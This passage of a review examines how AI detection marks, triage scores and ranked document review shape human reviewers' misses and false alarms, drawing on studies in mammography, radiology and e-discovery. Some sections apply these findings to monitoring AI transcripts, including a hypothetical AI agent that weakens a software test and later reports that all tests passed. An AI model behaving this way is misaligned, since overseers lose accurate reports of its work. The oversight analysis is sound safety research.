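Here that is 1/49 × (0.20 ÷ 0.76), or about 0.005, so only about one unmarked mammogram in 190 contained a cancer, compared with one in 50 overall. This rarity would strengthen the low-prevalence effect when people searched unmarked images. The data fit this explanation, since the gap in misses between 2% and 50% prevalence was largest for unmarked cancers. Better software would make cancers in unmarked images rarer still. If it left only 5% of cancers unmarked, about one unmarked image in 750 would contain one.

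False alarms were very uncommon in this experiment because people were looking for one specific cancer. In the paper's later experiments, people searched for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, and wrong marks increased false alarms as well as misses. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the box.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found a similar harm when people searched for a letter T among Ls while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. According to Kunar's account, wrong marks did more harm at 10% prevalence than when targets were common. In one experiment the marks appeared automatically, and in another people clicked on an area to get the software's recommendation. Wrong marks did less harm when people clicked, but Drew and colleagues compared each arrangement only with unaided search, not with the other.

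### Showing the marks later

Kunar made that comparison in 2022 using mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. Each of her two experiments had 20 untrained volunteers, who examined 1,000 mammograms in each arrangement. Of the 100 mammograms with cancer, 60 had a box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

In the first experiment, volunteers either saw the boxes immediately or gave an answer and then chose whether to check it with CAD. When given the choice, they checked only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers when checking was optional, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but had fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Kunar discarded 14.3% of the answers as implausibly fast or too slow, so some volunteers were evidently rushing.

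In the second experiment, volunteers could not choose whether to see the boxes. They searched each mammogram unaided and answered, then saw any box and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers this way and 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, with no reliable difference in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Volunteers did not do reliably better on unmarked cancers, and they did worse on correctly marked ones, missing 11% instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that they sometimes stuck to their first answer even after a correct box appeared.

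These averages also show how heavily people depended on correct marks. They imply that volunteers missed about 40% to 64% of the cancers that lacked a correct mark when the boxes appeared immediately, and about 26% to 36% when they searched first. The figure within each range depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each type of trial or to each cancer. In both arrangements, volunteers missed wrongly marked cancers less often than unmarked ones.

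The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Volunteers took 1.25 seconds on average for their first answer and 0.52 seconds for the second, so they can hardly have searched the image again. Kunar thinks the box made them think they had missed something, so they changed their answer to "present". They did not have to say where the cancer was, so this counted as finding it even if the box was on healthy tissue. A radiologist who made the same mistake might call the right patient back but examine the wrong spot. But if volunteers had agreed with every box, their false alarms should have increased too, and Kunar finds the overall pattern puzzling.

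### Stopping after checking the mark

A wrong mark can also end a search too soon. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested this in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* with 163 people, most of them recruited online. Each display had 12 letters on a background that resembled breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T among the Ls. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of those without. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

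| | No circles | Circle right 25% of the time | Circle right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle was around the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was around an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, with a circle around an L | 4.4 s (no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Reliable circles helped overall, but when they were wrong, people found a third fewer Ts than with no circles. The shorter search times suggest that people checked the circled letter, saw an L and stopped too soon. Unreliable circles did not cause this drop. People still checked the circled letter early, but then searched the rest of the display about as thoroughly as those who saw no circles.

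This difference makes sense because, once someone had seen that the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% with reliable circles and 43% with unreliable ones. When Moher and colleagues questioned people afterwards, those with reliable circles gave a lower estimate of that chance. They also stopped sooner on displays with no circle, so they had become quicker to give up in general.

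If *a* is the share of targets that have a correct mark, the overall hit rate with reliable marks is

*a* × 89% + (1 − *a*) × 42%.

If the hit rates stay constant, marks beat the unaided 63% once *a* exceeds about 45%. In practice the hit rates change with *a*, because people trust poor marks less. Moher and colleagues point out that real software may also fail on the images people find hardest. The targets it misses would then be harder to find even if people didn't quit early.

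Ts were fairly common in this experiment, and early quitting may work differently when targets are rare. In the 2017 mammogram experiment, people spent longer on healthy images with a box than on those without one. At 2% prevalence, an unmarked image is almost certainly healthy, so people may quit early mostly on unmarked images. That would also explain why they missed unmarked cancers most often.

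### Marks that show how suspicious something is

Older CAD systems typically drew a binary mark, which looks the same whether the software's score is barely or far above its threshold. Most such marks are false when cancer is rare. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system that drew about 2.5 false marks per set of four films. In UK screening, where about 0.86% of women have cancer, that would mean roughly 290 false marks for every cancer. Readers have to dismiss nearly all marks, and may dismiss a correct one by habit. In one study covered in the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks.

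Graded marks show which places deserve the most attention. The system with 2.5 false marks per case drew larger symbols where its algorithm estimated a higher probability of cancer. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) compared graded with binary marks and concluded that graded ones can be more effective. This is plausible, because a reader who is unsure about a spot can give more weight to a strong mark than to a weak one. Grading helps less when a target scores near zero, because the reader sees a faint mark or none.

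Some AI products already grade the areas they mark. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* describes commercial software that outlines or colours suspicious areas and gives each a score from 0 to 100%. Higher scores mean cancer is more likely, but a score of 60% does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of cancer. People reading the mammograms would need to know how often areas with that score turn out to be cancer in the population they screen.

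Wording can also express certainty. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a short message beside the mammogram. Their four experiments had 39, 39, 38 and 36 students, who each examined 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The simulated CAD was right 67% of the time. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms.

In two experiments, only mammograms that the software flagged had a message, which was "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the other two, unflagged mammograms also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Overall, students missed more unflagged cancers than flagged ones, and gave more false alarms on flagged healthy mammograms than on unflagged ones. The gap in misses was wider when every mammogram had a message.

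Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the only message was "Cancer Present". False alarms did not differ reliably between the four versions. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics, but the evidence for the firmer wording is weak. Different students saw each version, and those who saw only "Cancer Likely" missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which the researchers could not explain. The experiments also provide little evidence about graded marks, because every flagged mammogram in an experiment had the same message, so students could not tell from the wording which flags were stronger.

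### Automation bias and early quitting

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. The extra false alarms in Patterson and Kunar's experiments are a fairly clear example. Their messages did not point to any place in the image, so they could not have drawn people's eyes to a particular spot. Someone who quits a search early may miss the target without misjudging anything they examined, because they stop before they reach it. The shorter searches in the letter experiment are evidence of early quitting.

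A reviewer who misses an unmarked target may have seen it and dismissed it because it had no mark, or may never have looked at it. Eye tracking can help distinguish these errors. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found that people looked at less of a display when computer-aided detection (CAD) marks were present, which suggests incomplete search.

Searching the image unaided before the marks appear mainly addresses automation bias, because people form a judgement before they see the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read mammograms this way. It may not prevent early quitting, since people who expect help later can search less carefully at first. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2019) tracked eye movements and found that people covered less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. Kunar disputes that this makes the procedure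 worse, because her volunteers missed fewer cancers overall. However, they were no more reliable at finding unmarked cancers, which are the ones a careless first search could cause people to miss.

Explicit warnings may reduce both misses and false alarms when a mark is wrong. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), people who received a strong warning about the drawbacks of CAD made fewer of both errors on wrongly marked images and still benefited from correct marks. Their discriminability (d′) also improved on wrongly marked images, so the warning did more than shift their criterion, though it did not entirely remove over-reliance.

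To discourage reviewers from stopping once they have checked the marks, an organisation could plant known targets and leave them unmarked. Reviewers would then learn that unmarked places sometimes contain targets. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets improved detection of similar real ones, but they did not test planted targets alongside software marks. Omitting the "all clear" message from unflagged items is easier, and Patterson and Kunar's results give it some support.

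### Highlighted passages in AI transcripts

Applying these findings to AI transcripts is again an inference from images to text. If reviewers respond to highlighted text as they do to boxes on images, they will find correctly highlighted harm faster and more often. They will also report some harmless passages as harmful because of the highlighting, and miss more of the harm that isn't highlighted.

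Early quitting could be worse with text. The volunteers saw a whole mammogram at once and usually answered within seconds, while a long transcript may take an hour to read. Reviewers who jump between highlights in a transcript therefore save far more time but also leave far more unread. Some harm is also hard to spot unless passages that look innocent separately are read together. For example, an AI agent might weaken a software test early in a session and report much later that all tests passed. If only the report is highlighted, a reviewer who reads just the highlights may see nothing wrong.

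Reviewers' average hit rate could rise even as they miss more of one kind of harm. Suppose the highlighter marks 75% of harmful passages, and reviewers perform as people did with reliable circles in the letter experiment. Their overall hit rate would rise from 63% to about 77%. But if the unmarked 25% were all one kind of harm that the highlighter cannot detect, such as quiet sabotage, their hit rate for that kind would fall from 63% to 42%.

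For short outputs, reviewers could record a judgement before the highlights appear. With long transcripts, this would use up most of the time that highlighting saves. A team could instead plant known harms in transcripts, withhold the highlights from a random share of them, and measure how many more harms reviewers miss when only other passages are highlighted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harms found from 63% without highlights to 42% with them, the team would need about 85 planted harms in transcripts with highlights only on other passages, and another 85 in transcripts without highlights.

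If the same model chooses the transcripts and highlights the passages, each transcript in the queue will probably have a highlight on whatever gave it a high score. The reviewer may stop after judging that passage, whether or not it is harmful, and miss harm elsewhere in the transcript. Moher and colleagues note that people who find one target in an image often miss a second, and an AI system that has misbehaved once in a session may well have done so more than once.

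## Sorting medical scans by AI score

Software can also give a whole scan a single score, which a hospital can use to decide how many radiologists read the scan and how soon. The largest tests of this sorting come from breast screening. Sorting also changes the reading, because radiologists see cancers far more often in a list of high-scoring scans than in an ordinary list.

### Reading a list full of cancers

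Researchers in Sweden studied this change with screening mammograms of 758 women from Karolinska University Hospital. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the scan, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. The hospital still had records of the decisions its radiologists made when the scans first came in, between 2010 and 2013.

Three other radiologists then read the scans as one list. Two of them read each scan independently, and two of the radiologists discussed any scan that either reader had flagged. Nobody told them how many cancers to expect. Six weeks later they read the list again with a commercial AI system, which labeled each scan positive or negative and marked suspicious areas.

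| | Original screening | List with 50% cancer | Same list with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (hit rate) | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Criterion | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two rows assume bell curves of equal width. The criterion is

−½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

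so zero is halfway between the two peaks and a positive number means reluctance to flag.

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more of the 379 cancers than the original readers had. They also wrongly flagged 124 healthy women, compared with six for the original readers. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally became more willing to flag it, which would be the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

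A looser criterion explains only part of the difference, though. With a d′ of 2.4, radiologists could have found 81% of the cancers while wrongly flagging only about 6% of healthy women, but these radiologists flagged 33%. This may be because they had no earlier mammograms or patient histories, while the original readers knew about biopsies and symptoms. They were also different people from the original readers, and their false alarms did not send any woman for further tests.

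Part of the drop in d′ may also come from assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cancers vary more than healthy breasts, from obvious lumps to tumours that hardly show, so their curve may be wider. If it were nearly three times as wide as the healthy curve, a shift in criterion alone would reproduce all three results almost exactly. That is a large difference, though, and the missing histories seem likely to have mattered as well. The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size or the fall in d′.

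AI advice moved the criterion more than a third of the way back towards its original value. The system's threshold was set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer scans than the radiologists did. With its advice, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found unaided and found 16 they had missed without it. When they changed a decision, they mostly withdrew a flag. On moderately suspicious scans, about a third of the flags they withdrew were on real cancers, and they deferred to the system more often when the signs were subtle.

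The researchers built this list from known diagnoses, which no hospital has for new scans. A list sorted by AI score would contain fewer cancers, and its healthy scans would look suspicious, so false alarms would be harder to avoid. If the software that sorted the list also gave the verdicts, most scans near the top would have a positive verdict, which would encourage radiologists to flag them. In this study, the software's verdicts mostly discouraged radiologists from flagging scans.

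### Two radiologists for high scores and one for the rest

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could identify which scans need two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

In the AI group of Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' 2023 study, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and on scans that scored 8 to 10 they could also turn on marks around suspicious places after a first look. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to call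 the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

If a share *q* of scans goes to two radiologists and the rest go to one, readings fall by (1 − *q*)/2 compared with double reading. About 7.2% of scans had a score of 10, which gives a reduction of 46%. The actual reduction was 44%, because radiologists also held meetings on difficult cases and some scans had no score.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the control group.

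No scan in the AI group was supposed to have more readers than a scan in the control group, so extra reading can't explain the additional cancers detected. Routing scans by score reduced the workload, but the additional detections probably came from giving radiologists the scores and marks and instructing them to call back the highest-scoring women. The lighter workload may also have let them read more carefully. The trial tested all of this together, so its results don't show how much each part contributed.

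Other studies used AI differently and found smaller gains. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and a Korean study in which single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. It advises against averaging these results with those from MASAI because the three studies addressed different questions. The evidence for routing by score depends heavily on one trial, with one AI product and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

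### Cancers that appeared after screening

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the screening scan, and others grew later.

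*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's requirement that AI-supported screening not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not show that AI lowered the rate. Screening found 80.5% of known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

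The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet the diagnosed totals were about 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would not have been diagnosed within two years.

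Many of the extra cancers may be dangerous ones that radiologists caught early. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade, and some might never have caused harm. Similarly, if a new ranker brought a team reviewing AI outputs many more mild cases, the team's count of harms found could rise much faster than the number of serious harms it prevented.

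### What happens to cancers with low scores

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The breakdown leaves out 306 scans that the software failed to score, none of which led to a cancer diagnosis at screening.

| AI score | Scans | Planned readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found | Women called back who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
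| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 | 50% |
| 9 | 3,212 | 1 | 23 | 140 | 20% |
| 8 | 3,139 | 1 | 7 | 448 | 11% |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 | 2% |

The 490 scans in the software's highest-risk category were 1.2% of the total but contained more than half of the cancers found. Radiologists also used their own judgment, calling back only 189 of those 490 women despite the instruction. Of the 189, 136 had cancer.

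A radiologist reading the low-scoring scans in the bottom row at 50 an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, would find about one cancer every 100 hours. The laboratory experiments suggest that people in this position become reluctant to flag anything, and these radiologists would also know from the score that cancer is unlikely. The Karolinska researchers likewise expect radiologists to miss more cancers when they read a list of low-risk scans.

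The trial's designers wanted part of this effect. They showed radiologists the scores in the hope that this would help them raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. Any harm from this choice would fall on women whose cancers have low scores. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful bias in the early results, since false alarms did not rise, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time. A steady false-alarm rate is also weak evidence that radiologists read low-scoring scans safely, because the likely error on those scans is a missed cancer.

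The breakdown by score can't reveal those misses because it counts only cancers that radiologists found. If they had overlooked another six visible cancers among the low-scoring scans, the row would look the same. The overall interval-cancer rate doesn't show whether this happened either, since better detection among high-scoring scans could offset worse detection among the rest.

In the Norwegian data reported in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same rates applied to the mix of cancers in MASAI's control group, about 76% of all known cancers would score 10. That is a better estimate of queue recall than 87%, though no ranker could identify a tumour that was not yet visible.

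A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but only 44.5% of interval cancers. It was better than the earlier version at picking out cancers that radiologists already find, but no better at picking out those they miss. A developer who tests a ranker only on harmful outputs that reviewers have already caught could see a similar gain and wrongly conclude that the ranker had improved overall.

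If the Norwegian 45% also applied to MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have had scores of 1 to 9. Single readers found 36 cancers with those scores in the first 40,000 women, or about 48 if the same rate held for all 53,000. They would therefore have found about half of the cancers in the scans they read. This is a rough estimate, and it does not mean the scores made the readers careless, since many of the missed tumours may have been invisible or very hard to see.

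A screening programme could test for carelessness by hiding the scores on a random share of low-scoring scans. But at one cancer per 5,100 scans, each group would need about 150,000 scans just to include 30 cancers. Adding scans with known cancers to the low-risk list would be quicker.

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every scan, a safeguard that a short review queue lacks. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated removing this safeguard in *Use of artificial intelligence in triaging of chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*. They sorted chest X-rays of 1,964 outpatients by AI score, counted the lower half as negative and had radiologists read the upper half with AI help. This process found 197 of 236 abnormal X-rays, compared with 195 when radiologists read everything unaided.

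Since all 197 came from the upper half, at most 39 abnormal X-rays were in the unread half. However, the comparison favors sorting because radiologists had AI help only in the shortened version, and that help may have made up for abnormal X-rays missed in the unread half. About 12% of the X-rays were abnormal, so the result is also weak evidence about targets as rare as one in 10,000.

### Lists that radiologists read to the end

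Many hospitals use AI scores only to reorder a worklist that radiologists read in full, so sorting mainly affects how long each patient waits. It doesn't give radiologists more time to read, and moving some scans forward moves others back.

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated AI sorting of chest X-rays for a university hospital in Hamburg. They measured how quickly X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported them, then generated about a million artificial cases over 11,000 simulated days. Software checked each X-ray for eight findings and ranked it by the most urgent one it detected. The most urgent of the eight was pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse.

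The waits below run from the X-ray to the finished report, in minutes.

| Order of the list | Average wait, pneumothorax | Longest wait, pneumothorax | Average wait, normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| AI with 5% false alarms | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| AI with 5% misses | 37 | 1,293 | 102 |
| AI with 5% false alarms and a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Perfect software | 30 | 320 | 132 |

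AI sorting more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a pneumothorax but lengthened the longest wait. If the software misses a pneumothorax and detects nothing else in the X-ray, it treats the X-ray as normal and puts it at the back of the queue. New X-rays with detected findings then keep moving ahead of it, which wouldn't happen if X-rays were read in order of arrival.

A more sensitive setting did not solve this problem. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the software missed 18% of pneumothoraces. Baltruschat and colleagues also tried a setting that missed only 5%, but it raised more false alarms and the longest wait grew slightly. The simulation included roughly 38,000 pneumothoraces, so the software still missed about 1,900, and a few of those were almost certain to arrive at a very busy time.

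The remedy was a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray moves to the front of the queue whatever its score. The longest wait for a pneumothorax fell from 1,178 minutes to 979, while the average rose by only three minutes. If the limit is too short, nearly every X-ray reaches it and the software's order no longer matters.

A maximum wait works only if people have enough time to read the whole list. In the earlier example, reviewers can read 2,000 of every million AI outputs. The other 998,000 would eventually reach the limit, and reviewers would spend all their time on overdue outputs. In that case, a random sample of the low-ranked outputs is a better safeguard.

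### Measuring the time saved

Tests in working hospitals also report much shorter waits, but the size of the reduction depends on the comparison. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018), Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues applied software for detecting bleeding in the brain to 347 head scans ordered as routine at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. The software moved 94 of the scans to the urgent list, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those.

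The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans the software moved up and 512 minutes for the others. Arbabshirani and colleagues describe this as a 96% reduction, but the two figures come from different scans. The 512 minutes may still be a fair estimate of how long an urgent case would have waited on the routine list without the software. It would be too high if the scans moved up came more often from patients already in hospital, whose scans may be read sooner anyway.

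The software detected 70% of the bleeds, which implies that about 26 stayed on the slow list. Of the 60 it moved up, only five were new diagnoses in outpatients, the group for whom an early warning was likely to matter most. One of these patients was an 88-year-old woman on blood thinners. A radiologist read her scan within 39 minutes, her doctors reversed the blood thinning, and the bleeding did not grow.

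A specialist who did not know the study's purpose later reread the 34 scans that the software had flagged but the first radiologist had cleared, and found probable bleeding in four. The radiologists had apparently missed a few targets even near the front of the queue. If nobody rechecks such cases, they count as false alarms, which makes the software's measured precision too low.

Sorting helps less when people already read scans quickly. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View Delay* (Ginat, 2021) compared how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged head scans, among 8,723 that similar software had assessed. For emergency scans, the difference was not statistically significant.

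The biggest reported time savings can also include the effects of changes other than sorting. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time, they worked in order of arrival without AI. At least four weeks later, they followed an AI-sorted list and used software that drafted their reports. The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays, and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

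Reordering alone could not have made every category faster. Drafted reports helped, since the median time spent on each X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. But each radiologist had only about 130 X-rays, so saving a minute and a half on each would add up to little more than three hours by the end of the list, while average turnaround fell by 13 hours. The sessions also differed in that the first used live worklists during routine work and the second used a saved set of X-rays.

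The effect of sorting is easier to see within the second session, where the median turnaround was about 45 minutes shorter for critical X-rays than for normal ones. In the first session, turnaround did not differ reliably between categories. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Sridharan and colleagues did not measure whether the faster reports were as accurate. They point out that radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases, which suggests that the radiologists checked what the software proposed. But the radiologists added a finding that the software had not flagged in only 3% of cases, and they spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that it classed as normal. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking for what it missed. To find out which, a hospital would need an independent reading of the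 X-rays that the software had classed as normal.

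## Ranked review of documents and case files

The hospital software scored each scan once and did not learn from the radiologists' decisions. In document review, the ranking can change while people read, because the program learns from their judgements. Lawyers use such programs to find evidence, and scientists use them to find relevant studies among thousands of abstracts. Both groups need to find nearly all the relevant documents, so they have measured recall for years.

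### Ranked review against reading everything

In a US lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents on a subject. The other side must then search its files and hand over the *responsive* documents, those that match the request. Many lawyers assumed that the best way to search was to have people read every document. Grossman and Cormack tested this assumption in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), using data from a 2009 exercise organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

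The exercise used 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Two teams searched them for documents that matched five invented requests. A team from the University of Waterloo handled four requests with a ranker that learned from the team's judgements. The company H5 handled the fifth with a large set of precise search queries, which its staff refined repeatedly. On average, the teams read 1.9% of the collection for each request.

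For comparison, law students and professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used these judgements to estimate what the same people would have found by reading the whole collection. Teams could appeal a judgement to a senior lawyer, who made the final decision.

| Subject of the request | Recall, teams | Recall, reading everything | Precision, teams | Precision, reading everything |
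|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not, since it came from only two of the five requests. The safer conclusion is that the teams found about as many responsive documents while doing one-fiftieth of the reading.

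Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% plainly responsive and only 4% debatable. One of the plainly responsive documents was an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They cite research by Wolfe's group on rare targets when discussing such mistakes. The exercise didn't vary prevalence, so it can't show that rarity caused the misses, but it shows that people can overlook obvious targets in text as well as in images.

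The comparison has two weaknesses. Cormack ran the Waterloo system, so he was evaluating his own work. The teams also had little reason to appeal against mistakes that helped their scores, which may have biased the final judgements in their favour.

### A ranker that learns during the review

The Waterloo method became known as *continuous active learning*. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, tested it in the following form:

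1. Someone runs a keyword search, and a reviewer labels 1,000 of the results as responsive or not.
2. A program learns from these labels and scores every document in the collection.
3. The reviewer labels the 1,000 highest-scoring documents that nobody has read yet.
4. The program retrains on all the labels so far, which changes the order of the remaining documents.
5. The reviewer and the program repeat the last two steps until they have found enough.

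They compared this with two methods that separate training from review. In one, the reviewer labels randomly chosen documents, and the program then ranks the rest once. In the other, the reviewer labels the documents the program is least certain about before it makes the final ranking. The comparison covered eight searches, four based on the Enron exercise and four on real legal matters. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents in each search were relevant.

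Reviewers using continuous active learning had to read between 4,000 and 18,000 documents, depending on the search, to see 75% of the responsive ones. With random training, they had to read between 7,000 and 99,000, even when Cormack and Grossman chose the best amount of training in hindsight. Training on uncertain documents was nearly as efficient as continuous active learning if it stopped at the right moment. But in one search, stopping training at 2,000 documents meant reviewers had to read 237,000, compared with 7,000 at the best stopping point.

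The search with the lowest prevalence, for financial forecasts, had 1,826 responsive documents among 723,537. Continuous active learning found 75% of them within 6,000 readings, so nearly a quarter of what the reviewer read was responsive. Cormack and Grossman also tried replacing the keyword results in the first step with 1,000 random documents, only two of which were responsive. Finding 75% then took 637,000 readings, more than the roughly 543,000 that reading in random order would have taken.

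A random start is even less likely to work for harms as rare as one in 10,000, so a team looking for them would need a first example from elsewhere, such as a keyword search or a user's complaint. A single example may be enough. Cormack and Grossman's *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes a version that starts from a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document.

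These tests replayed earlier reviewers' decisions instead of using live reviewers, and they measured queue recall, not end-to-end recall. Those reviewers had recognised between 84% and 100% of the responsive documents, which shows that the program can learn from imperfect labels.

A live reviewer's mistakes might follow a less favourable pattern. Cormack and Grossman suspect that people judge better at the start, when they see many responsive documents. Responsive documents become scarce as the review goes on, and the laboratory results suggest that people would then miss more of them. In continuous active learning, a miss can also lead the program to rank similar documents lower.

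A program that starts from a keyword search might also keep finding documents like its first examples and never reach other kinds. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated searches for topics with several facets and found high recall for each facet. They had argued in 2014 that random training can have the same weakness. Their example is a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but quite possibly no relevant spreadsheets, and the program might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

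The simulations are reassuring for legal searches with a thousand or more relevant documents. But if only 100 outputs in a million are harmful, one kind of harm may have just two or three examples. The program can't learn to find that kind until one of the examples ranks high enough for someone to read it.

Large language models can work without a first example, because they can judge documents from a written description. In one legal case study, a generative AI tool reached 88% recall and a machine-learning tool 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that these figures are not comparable, because the tools had different objectives and different balances between recall and precision. Disagreement among the human assessors also affected the results. After adjusting for these differences, Cormack and Grossman conclude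 that the generative tool performed about as well as manual review. They also report that continuous active learning was highly effective and more efficient when trained on only 2,000 reviewer decisions.

Cormack and Grossman developed the method they favour, but they are right to object to comparing tools on recall alone, since a tool that flags every document has a recall of 100%. A fairer comparison has people read the same number of documents for each tool. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) takes this approach, measuring recall within a fixed judging budget.

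### Gain curves and collections that resist ranking

A *gain curve* plots the number of targets found against the number of items read. The figures below come from an invented collection of 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant.

| Records read | Found in ranked order | Found in random order, on average | Records read per additional find, ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 10 | 20 |
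| 2,000 | 88 | 20 | 77 |
| 4,000 | 95 | 40 | 286 |
| 7,000 | 98 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |

Random order gives a straight diagonal line. The ranked curve rises steeply and then flattens, because the ranker gives the last few relevant records low scores. Researchers often summarise the curve by *work saved over sampling*, which is the share of records left unread when recall reaches 95%, minus the 5% that random order would also leave unread. Here it is 60% − 5% = 55%.

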